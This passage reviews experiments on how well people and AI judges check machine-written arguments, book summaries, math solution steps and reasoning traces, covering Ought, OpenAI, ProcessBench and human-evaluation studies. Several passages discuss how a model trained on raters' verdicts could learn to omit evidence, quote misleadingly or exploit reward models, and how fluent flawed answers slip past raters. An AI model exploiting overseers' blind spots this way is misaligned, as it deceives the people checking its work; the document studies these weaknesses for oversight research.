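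The near-veto rule's success may not have been only luck. Raters tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Ought noted that using the average would have let more false claims through. This fits voting theory, in which pooling strengthens any tendency the raters share. If most raters accept a bad step, the problem can show up only in the few low estimates.

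When several raters strongly doubted the same step, the claim was usually false. Ought took the 25th percentile of the raters' estimates for each step. This figure was below 25% for at least one step in nine arguments for false claims, compared with one argument for a true claim. But the other 16 arguments for false claims had no such step.

The near-veto rule rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. It also becomes stricter as more people judge each step, because every extra rater may give a stray low estimate. Ought didn't keep the number of raters per step constant, so the rule was stricter for some steps than for others. The settings that worked best with seven or eight raters per step might work badly with twenty.

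Wide disagreement about individual steps underlay all this. Bowkis and colleagues expect such disagreement on hard research questions, but Ought's raters often disagreed even about whether a few short quotations supported a sentence about a film. Ought took this as a sign that its task wasn't clear enough to participants, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

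Subclaims made no clear difference either. With the most favourable settings for depth one, raters accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones. This was slightly worse than at depth two, but Ought said its results didn't show whether the two depths differed significantly. The setup also slightly favoured depth two, because raters judging the main claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-one raters had only 200 characters of supporting quotations. Ought considered this comparison among the most interesting to follow up, because factored evaluation is meant to handle longer arguments by adding levels.

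### How false claims got through

When Ought examined the mistakes made under the three-quarters rule, it counted nine false positives and listed nine arguments by number, but its reported precision and accuracy imply eight. With 12 true claims accepted, eight false positives give the reported precision of 0.60 and accuracy of 0.59, while nine would make both 0.57. The difference might come from a pooled estimate of exactly 50% that Ought treated differently in the two analyses, but Ought doesn't mention one. The false-positive rate is 32% with eight and 36% with nine.

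In eight of the nine arguments, raters overlooked the fact that part of a claim had no evidence behind it. In one example, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world although China had banned the film. In simplified form, the subclaims were that the reviewer:

- emphasised the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history
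- emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism
- described its politically charged reception
- was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

These subclaims concern the right film, politics and emotion, but none shows that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the *political statement*. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The flaw is in the step from the subclaims to the main claim, and a rater judging that step could have found it without reading the review, just by noticing that the excitement in the last subclaim was about the film as a whole.

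The second expert couldn't point out that evidence was missing, because rebuttals had to be quotations. The expert could quote a passage that contradicted the argument, but the review wouldn't contain a passage stating that the argument lacked a piece of evidence. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, supported by quotations. It also suggested better instructions for raters and smaller steps, because eight of the nine arguments had a step that was too complex. Seven of those eight were also missing evidence. Ought hadn't tried any of these changes.

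Other errors came from quotations that were misleading when an expert took them out of context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Both fit teenagers, but the reviewer was mocking immature adults. Other details in the review make this clear, such as one member of the group being a college graduate.

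Ought describes this pattern with two probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Someone who sees only the quotation should put the odds at 3 to 2 or more in favour of the claim, while someone who has read the whole review should put them at 9 to 1 or more against it. The rest of the review must therefore shift the odds by a factor of more than 13, but the opposing expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. Sometimes 300 would have been enough. In other cases the relevant details were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quotation could convey them.

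A rater who answers 60% here has judged the step correctly on the evidence they were given, and the step then passes the three-quarters rule. More raters, or more careful ones, would give the same answer, because they would all lack the same context. In the example of the film that China banned, however, closer attention to the step could have revealed the gap.

Some of the nine errors may not have been the raters' fault. Ought judged that in three arguments the main claim wasn't necessarily false, even though the expert had been at least 90% sure it was false. It also blamed poorly chosen rebuttals in two cases. Ought based these explanations on its own reading of the arguments and could list an argument under several causes, so the counts are only rough estimates of how common each problem was.

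The three-quarters rule also rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. With about four steps per argument, one would expect this result if raters independently accepted about 84% of sound steps. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. In six cases, the evidence in the review was too ambiguous or indirect for a short argument. For example, one reviewer expressed approval of a film through a long description of the small indignities that the main character suffers. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. Short quotations can therefore leave out good evidence for a true claim, as well as context that would show a claim to be false.

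### Limits of the design

No rater judged a complete depth-two argument. The experiment compared judging separate steps with judging a claim that had little or no argument behind it, so it can't show whether splitting an argument makes people better or worse at judging it. Testing this would require a second group of raters who saw the same subclaims, quotations and rebuttals all at once, as the judge usually does in a debate.

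The expert who chose each claim also built the argument for it, and was told to pick claims that suited depth-two arguments. These experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. They might have been worse at defending false claims than true ones, which would make the raters look more discerning than they were. The claims also stayed close to the text, so the results may not apply to arguments that need longer chains of inference.

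The raters also weren't always as isolated as the design intended. Many judged several steps of the same argument because there weren't enough participants. Ought tried to avoid this. It also asked people whether they had seen related material, and excluded their judgements if they had. It changed the instructions slightly during the experiment, but didn't expect this to affect the results much.

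The most important limitation for machine-written sub-answers is that people wrote all the arguments. The staff who wrote the false ones had to argue for claims they believed to be false, and they hadn't been trained on raters' feedback to be convincing. An AI system trained on raters' verdicts might learn to omit evidence when raters don't notice its absence, or to choose quotations that mislead out of context. The experiment identifies these weaknesses but can't show how often a model would exploit them.

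Ought had hoped to show that accuracy improves with depth, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. But it ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to software for forecasting. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) still described factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches". Evans (2020) shared the experiment on the online forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A commenter there, Wei Dai, later called the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-up. The publications listed in Ought's *Updates* include no later human experiment of this kind.

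In a 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, the team often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. Its findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. Ought was unsure whether anyone else was continuing the research, but named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested.

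Nobody appears to have repeated the step-by-step experiment with people on a larger scale. More recent human studies tend to examine other situations. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), for example, participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

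## Experiments with machine-written pieces: book summaries and steps of mathematics

People wrote every argument in Ought's experiments. In two later OpenAI studies, a language model wrote the pieces, people rated them, and the researchers trained models on the ratings. Raters of book summaries often had only other machine-written summaries to judge them against, while raters of mathematical solutions could see every preceding step and knew the right answer.

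### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to summarise whole books. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. The model usually condensed the resulting 20 or so summaries into a single summary of the whole book in two more rounds.

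People wrote some summaries for the model to imitate. They also compared the model's summaries and chose the better ones, and the researchers used these choices to train the model with RLHF. Raters considered whether a summary covered the important information, was accurate and made sense by itself. For higher-level summaries, they also considered whether the summary described larger themes instead of listing events.

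Raters could read the original passage when judging a passage summary, but for a higher-level summary they saw only the lower-level summaries the model had condensed and summaries of earlier parts of the book. Wu and colleagues asked them to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. A higher-level summary therefore counted as accurate if it matched the summaries below it, whether or not those matched the book.

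The arrangement saved time. Raters took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree took.

### Scores from people who had read the books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book and each wrote a summary, then scored the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. When they compared two of the model's summaries, they agreed nearly 80% of the time about which was better.

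According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the average human-written summary scored about 6. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues expected this, because the final summary contains the errors from every level. The people who gave the final scores had also read the book, so they could see mistakes and omissions that the other raters couldn't. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but in either case good scores for the pieces were a poor guide to the quality of the whole.

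The final summaries often read like lists of events. Raters most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong people. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. In a summary of the novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, the main character's brother "Buzz" dies of a heroin overdose three months after the family reaches America. A paragraph later, Nana, a basketball player, also dies of a heroin overdose. The best human summary mentions only one brother, Nana, who becomes addicted to painkillers after an injury in high school.

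Information also disappeared because the model summarised each passage without having the questions that readers would later ask. The ordinary summaries fully answered only 10 of 100 questions about books and film scripts. When the model received the question at every level of the tree, it answered 29. Some questions seemed to be about the wrong text, so a perfect score was impossible.

More ratings at the higher levels didn't clearly help. A model trained on the whole tree did about as well as one trained only on the opening passages of each book and the summary that joined them, and a later version trained on the whole tree did worse. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the decline, and didn't rule out a bug or chance. They did notice that the input summaries got worse towards the top of the tree, and that raters agreed less often when their input was less coherent. The ratings were therefore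 probably least reliable at the top levels, where the most errors had accumulated.

### How an error reaches the top

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage".

Wu and colleagues don't say what happened to this error in higher-level summaries, but it could survive. Suppose the rater of the passage summary accepts it because the passage seems to support it. At the next level, the false proposal appears in one of a dozen summaries, and the model writes two condensed versions of them, only one of which mentions the proposal. Raters are instructed to penalise the omission of important information, so the rater prefers the version with the proposal. That choice is right given what the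 rater can see, but it trains the model to keep the error.

The same thing can happen at each level up to the final summary. An invitation to dance would probably have been left out early on, but the false proposal survives because it seems important. It also wouldn't look out of place, since the novel contains several real proposals. Even if another summary contradicted it, the rater would know only that one of the two was wrong.

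With so many passages, even rare errors of this kind can matter. If 1% of passage summaries contained a serious error that raters couldn't detect, and the errors were independent, 87% of books with 200 passages would have at least one. Most of these errors would disappear as the text got shorter, but raters would tend to keep the ones that sounded important.

More careful raters would make the same choices, as with the misleading quotations in Ought's experiment, unless they had access to the book. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of raters consulting the original text and using the lower summaries only as an aid, but they didn't try it, partly because their models could take in so little text. The tree does make errors easier to trace, since someone who doubted the proposal could follow it down through the summaries to the original passage and its surroundings.

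Later models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need a tree to summarise one. But to check the summary properly, a person still has to spend 12 hours reading the book.

### Rating each step of a solution

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people rate a model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, each written as a series of short steps. The rater saw the problem, the correct final answer and all the steps so far, and marked each new step as good (+1), wrong (−1) or neutral (0). A neutral step might be true but make no progress. For most of the project, raters stopped at the first wrong step.

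In one problem, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The first two steps only described an approach, and the rater marked both as neutral. In the third step, the model wrote that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴. The rater marked this step as wrong, and 2⁵ × 10⁴ is in fact 320,000. The model then factored 20! correctly over several steps, but it used the wrong factorization of 200,000 and got 320,000 instead of 40,000. A rater who saw only the last step would have found correct arithmetic, but might have noticed that a factor of 200,000 can't be larger than 200,000.

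The researchers collected about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a model, usually called a process reward model, that estimates how likely each step is to be correct. The model scores a whole solution by multiplying the estimates for its steps, which is a graded version of the rule that every step must pass.

Lightman and colleagues favoured convincing wrong solutions, which had a high score from the current reward model but a wrong final answer. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the reward model has missed, and a human label shows where it is. Randomly chosen solutions would have wasted much of the raters' time, because many contain obvious mistakes that the reward model can already detect. The researchers retrained the reward model after each round and used it to select the next batch. In a smaller simulation, this selection made each label about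 2.6 times as useful. The method was possible only because software could check the final answers. The book study had no equivalent way to find summaries that were convincing but wrong.

To test the labels, the researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems and used the reward model to select one for each problem. The selected solution had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

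Software had rated the final answers, so the experiment didn't compare two ways of using human raters. The two reward models were also trained on different solutions, with about ten times as many for the one trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using their large step-level reward model to supply the labels in place of human raters. Training on step labels worked better there too. A step label shows where a mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one somewhere.

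Judging steps of mathematics was easier for raters than judging book summaries. They could see the reasoning that led up to each step, so any earlier error was in text they could read. A step in a mathematics problem is also usually right or wrong, whereas people can reasonably disagree about what belongs in a summary. Raters could also use the correct answer as a check.

The comparison shows that the raters' labels were good enough to train a better reward model, but not how many errors the raters missed. The researchers also used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. They didn't train the model that wrote the solutions to earn higher scores, so it had no chance to learn which faulty steps would pass.

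### Experts disagree about where the mistake is

Later attempts to label harder problems suggest that human step labels are less precise than they look. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step in solutions written by twelve models. These experts didn't have to solve the problems, but they still hesitated when they weren't sure how a correct solution should go, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

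Three experts judged each solution, and the researchers brought in up to two more if the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts gave the same verdict. The next table describes the remaining solutions, which range from school mathematics (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

| Problem set | First three experts agreed, sound solutions | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step |
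|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% | 51.8% |

Experts may agree that a solution is faulty but not on where it first goes wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured this with difficult physics questions. In a pilot, six people judged 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the first faulty step. Some of this drop is to be expected because there are many steps to choose from. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning, such as an approach the model tries and then abandons.

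Inconsistent labels can damage a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) deliberately reversed some of Lightman and colleagues' labels and found that one common type of step-level reward model was highly sensitive to these errors.

Good labels also take more work as the problems get harder. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test based on advanced mathematics, 52 people labelled solutions in one round of grading and three of review. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. By contrast, a rater spent less than five minutes on the problem about 20! and 200,000.

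### Right answers with faulty steps

The last column of the table shows that, on the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions with a right answer contained a faulty step. A rater who checked only the final answer would accept all of these solutions. The true share of flawed solutions may be higher, because the researchers discarded solutions when experts disagreed about where the error was.

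Some of these solutions are plainly invalid. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then states the correct answer, x = 73, in the next step.

However, many faulty steps don't undermine the argument for the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from three leading models, and 154 had the right answer. Of these, 24 contained an error, but the argument for the answer failed in only two. The other errors were in abandoned or repaired lines of reasoning, in side remarks, or in calculations that didn't affect the result. The sample is small, and the study used different problems and newer models than *ProcessBench*, so it doesn't show whether serious errors have become rarer.

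Lightman and colleagues' raters knew the correct answer, as did the *ProcessBench* experts. Yeadon and colleagues tested how this knowledge affects AI checkers by having eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's answer was wrong, having the correct answer raised the share of faulty solutions the models caught by 30 percentage points. When the solution's answer was right but a step was faulty, the share fell by 8 points, though the margin of error included no change.

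The researchers then told seven of the checkers that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of faulty solutions these checkers caught was 39 percentage points lower than when they were given no answer. Claude Fable 5, the best checker without an answer, went from catching 83% to 19%. People may react differently, and the *ProcessBench* experts did find many faulty steps in solutions with right answers. But if human raters have the same tendency, knowing the answer would make them better at catching wrong answers without making them better at checking arguments. Mistakes in the answer key could also mislead them, and Yeadon and colleagues judged that 16 of the 99 questions they examined from a well-known test had faulty reference answers.

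### What replaced human step ratings

Because human labels were expensive, many researchers turned to automatic ones. A common method takes a solution up to a certain step and has a model finish it several times. If any attempt reaches the right final answer, the method labels the step as correct. But a capable model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a correct step, so the label partly measures the model's ability to finish the problem.

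Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared reward models trained on human labels from Lightman and colleagues with others trained on automatic labels. They tested how well each model located errors, using a score out of 100 that combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. They also had each model choose the best of eight solutions.

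| Source of step labels | Training examples | Score for locating errors | Right final answer, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as rater | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Repeated attempts to finish the solution | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were best for locating errors, even with less than a third as many examples, but worst for choosing solutions with right answers. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. The researchers argue that judging by final answers is misleading, because a reward model can score just as well if it accepts faulty steps that lead to right answers. Someone who cares only about final answers would see little reason to pay for human step labels.

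Some developers stopped using step-level reward models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried them early while developing its R1 reasoning model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it dropped them because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and judge, and because the model being trained would inevitably learn to exploit the reward model. For an early version of R1, DeepSeek instead used simple rules to check the final answer and its format. These rules are harder to exploit, but they reward a right answer even if the reasoning is faulty.

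Step-level training continued in 2026, but the published methods rely much less on new human labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses step labels from a language model. Its developers checked only 50 of the labelled solutions and agreed with 84% of the model's labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check steps by rewarding it only for correct verdicts on whole solutions. Other researchers train step checkers with formal verification software, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

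People still label steps for tests of these systems. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of scientific and logical reasoning, three people looked for the first error in each solution. People also check models' labels, as in the audit that *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes. The checkers saw the problem, its correct answer, the solution's steps, and a model's verdict on each step with a written justification. They counted a label as correct only if both the verdict and the justification seemed reasonable, so a convincing justification could lead them to accept a wrong label.

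## Experiments that show or hide the reasoning behind an answer

The mathematics raters could read every step behind an answer, but people who use an AI system's sub-answer often see only the answer or a short explanation of it. To find out how much the missing reasoning matters, researchers can show different people the same kind of answers with different amounts of reasoning and compare their verdicts.

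Palod and colleagues ran such an experiment with questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants, high-school graduates recruited online, knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics but mostly couldn't solve problems this hard. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the questions were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

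The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- only the question and the answer
- the full reasoning trace as well
- a summary of the trace, in fewer than 250 words, by another model
- an explanation of why the answer was correct, which a different model wrote afterwards
- that model's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

For the one-sided explanations, the researchers told the model to explain why the answer was correct even when it wasn't. People given these explanations were in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. The two-sided explanations resemble a debate between two systems, except that one model wrote both sides.

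| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, which can be checked against false trust. People who saw the trace accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong, so 27% of all answers were both wrong and accepted. Since half of all answers were wrong, these people accepted 54% of the wrong ones.

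### Whether traces only persuade

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because both lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures for traces don't fit this description, since a trace that only persuaded people would have led them to accept more of both the right and the wrong answers. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones.

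The description fits one-sided explanations a little better. With these, people accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often and wrong answers 4 points more often.

The paper's introduction also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but by the paper's definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. A footnote suggests that these participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without seeing any reasoning. If so, the other groups learned something from what they read.

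With either the summary or the two-sided explanation, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanation as the only condition that did both. They favour the two-sided explanation, but it led to the same accuracy as the trace. The trace helped people recognise right answers, while the two-sided explanation helped them reject wrong ones.

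None of these differences is clearly larger than the noise. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference in false-positive rates between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The largest such difference is 11 points, between the one-sided and two-sided explanations. The increase in right answers accepted with the trace is slightly larger than its margin of error, but these margins assume that every judgement is independent. Each person made several, so the true margins are probably wider. With this many comparisons, one difference may also look large by chance. The paper reports no significance tests for these results.

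The study therefore can't show which kind of text is best, but it gives better evidence about the overall error rate. Every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, even though participants lost money for each mistake. Majority voting wouldn't help much at these rates. With five raters who make independent mistakes, the majority would accept 57% of wrong answers if each rater accepts 54%, and 44% if each accepts 47%.

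A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, also supports the worry about persuasion. On general-knowledge questions, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

### Familiarity and helpfulness

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to work it out with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The next table shows how accurate their verdicts were.

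| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasons for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best when they were shown no reasoning. They had written down their own answer first, so they could compare it with the machine's.

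The people in the last column are closest to a rater who can't check a sub-answer. They did slightly worse than chance when they saw only the answer, and better with every kind of text. The trace gave them the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust, at 43.9% compared with 45.9% for the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation did best only among people who thought they might solve the problem with time. The paper doesn't give the sizes of these subgroups, and they may be very small, since a figure such as 61.5% could come from as few as 13 judgements.

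After each verdict, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces. A different model had written the one-sided explanations after seeing only the question and R1's answer. The explanations people rated highest could therefore have described how R1 reached its answer only by coincidence.

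People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% when they didn't. The published rates imply that people who found the trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, barely distinguishing between them, while people who found it unhelpful accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones.

This is the study's strongest sign that plausible reasoning makes people less critical, but the cause is uncertain. Participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. A person's attitude to AI could also affect both the verdict and the rating. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to flawed reasoning about moral questions, cites evidence that people who view AI favourably are more likely to rely on it too much.

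### Finding planted errors

People do much better when the problems are easier and the researchers have planted the mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 answered questions about arithmetic, logic and facts in six formats, such as a plain step-by-step trace or a plan followed by its execution. The researchers then inserted one mistake into some of the solutions. Participants had to select the faulty step or say there wasn't one.

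With the plain trace, people selected the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of sound traces. When the model first wrote a plan, these figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, although slightly more people preferred this format overall. When the model split the problem into smaller ones, people found 90.5% of the errors but also reported errors in 20.8% of sound traces.

These percentages also come from few judgements. The figures for the plain trace would fit people flagging 21 of 22 faulty traces and 2 of 26 sound ones. With so few faulty traces, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 77%. The differences in false alarms between formats could come from two or three people.

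The design may also have made the errors easier to spot. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, with a planted error in some versions. A participant who noticed that one version gave a different number from the rest could find the mistake without following the reasoning. Somebody judging a single sub-answer usually has no other versions to compare it with.

In another experiment, each explanation was about a different problem, and people found fewer errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, analysed results from 125 undergraduates who checked solutions to grade-school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions, with the reasoning in one of four formats: ordinary text, text that appeared one step at a time, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram.

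| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. The second column is more informative because students couldn't identify the faulty step just by assuming there was one. Those who read ordinary text failed to identify it about a third of the time, although the arithmetic was meant for children.

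All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text, but the experiment doesn't show why, because these formats also added a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour. The paper gives exactly the same overall test statistic for correct verdicts, faulty steps and response times, which suggests a reporting mistake. The comparisons between formats have different statistics, so they may be unaffected.

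### Why a model's own errors are harder to find

Readers of plain traces in Lim and colleagues' experiment located more than 95% of the planted errors, while readers of R1's traces on the exam questions accepted 54% of its wrong answers. The exam questions were also much harder, so the difference can't be due only to whether the errors were planted. But there are several reasons to expect planted errors to be easier to find even in otherwise similar problems.

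Lim and colleagues planted errors because they needed to know where each one was, and because a model's natural mistakes are hard to control across six formats. They kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format. The planted errors were therefore in problems that were easy for the model. A model makes more of its own mistakes on problems that are hard for it, and those are often hard for the reader as well.

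The planted errors were also either miscalculations or premises that contradicted the problem or an earlier step, both of which a reader can find in the text itself. A model's own mistake may instead be a false fact that sounds right, an unsuitable method applied correctly, or an omitted consideration. A reader can't find these by checking the text for consistency.

An inserted mistake can leave further clues. Suppose a correct solution contains the lines "17 × 6 = 102" and "102 + 8 = 110". If a researcher changes only the first result to 112, the next line no longer follows from it. A model that wrote 112 by mistake would probably continue with "112 + 8 = 120", which does follow, so the reader would have one chance to notice the error instead of two.

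Training a model on raters' verdicts can widen the difference between planted errors and the model's own, because the errors that remain may be mostly ones that raters miss. The rate at which people catch planted errors is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to the typical rate for a model's own errors. A better comparison would test both kinds of error in problems of the same difficulty.

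### Readers who fill in the gaps

A reader can also make a flawed answer seem better than it is by supplying what is missing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three raters assessed answers from four chatbots over three rounds. Two analysts assessed the same answers, then looked for patterns in the raters' scores and comments. They concluded that fluent, well-structured answers made raters more likely to "repair and fill in the gaps", resolve contradictions themselves, and treat speculation as reasonable detail.

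In one case, the user wanted to see Japan's cherry blossoms but could travel only in mid-May. The chatbot suggested three cherry blossom festivals held at other times of year, and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossoms would be over by mid-May. Raters rarely objected to irrelevant material of this kind, and often treated extra detail as an advantage.

Another question was about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes to it. None of the raters reported the contradiction.

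Raters also tended to give better scores to long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. They didn't do this consistently, and sometimes gave poor scores to accurate answers with credible sources. They often confused criteria they were supposed to score separately, and seem to have relied on a general impression instead.

Gap-filling could explain some of the mistakes in Ought's film-review experiment, where raters accepted arguments even though part of the claim had no evidence. A reader who assumes that the missing evidence exists may not notice the gap, so an answer can mislead them without containing a convincing falsehood.

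This evidence is suggestive but limited. All the raters and analysts belonged to the research team, and they reported an overwhelming workload. Oliveira and colleagues didn't compare fluent answers with less fluent versions of the same content, so they couldn't measure how much fluency contributed.

### How much of the source a judge needs

Some errors can't be detected from the answer alone, without the source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked how much it would cost to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An AI judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts, but it flagged the mistake when it also saw the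 passages.

Kumar and colleagues used only AI models as judges. They tested them on 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone. Guessing would score 50%. Three models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% when they saw only the claim, and between 77.5% and 79.5% when they also saw the document. Seeing the document made a much larger difference than the choice of model, even though the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

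Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 166 answers to questions, showing it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which amounted to 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per sound answer, so the short version narrowly failed the standard that the researchers had set in advance. When the judge saw everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

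The judge's results depended on which material it saw. In another test, the researchers gave it the source for a different question. It found more of the marked errors than it had with no source, because it criticised more of the text and some of the extra criticism happened to be right. But its false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer.

When the judge checked news summaries against the original article, its balanced accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.8% if it also saw a good summary written by a person. The researchers think the judge treated the human summary as the standard and rejected true statements missing from that summary. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

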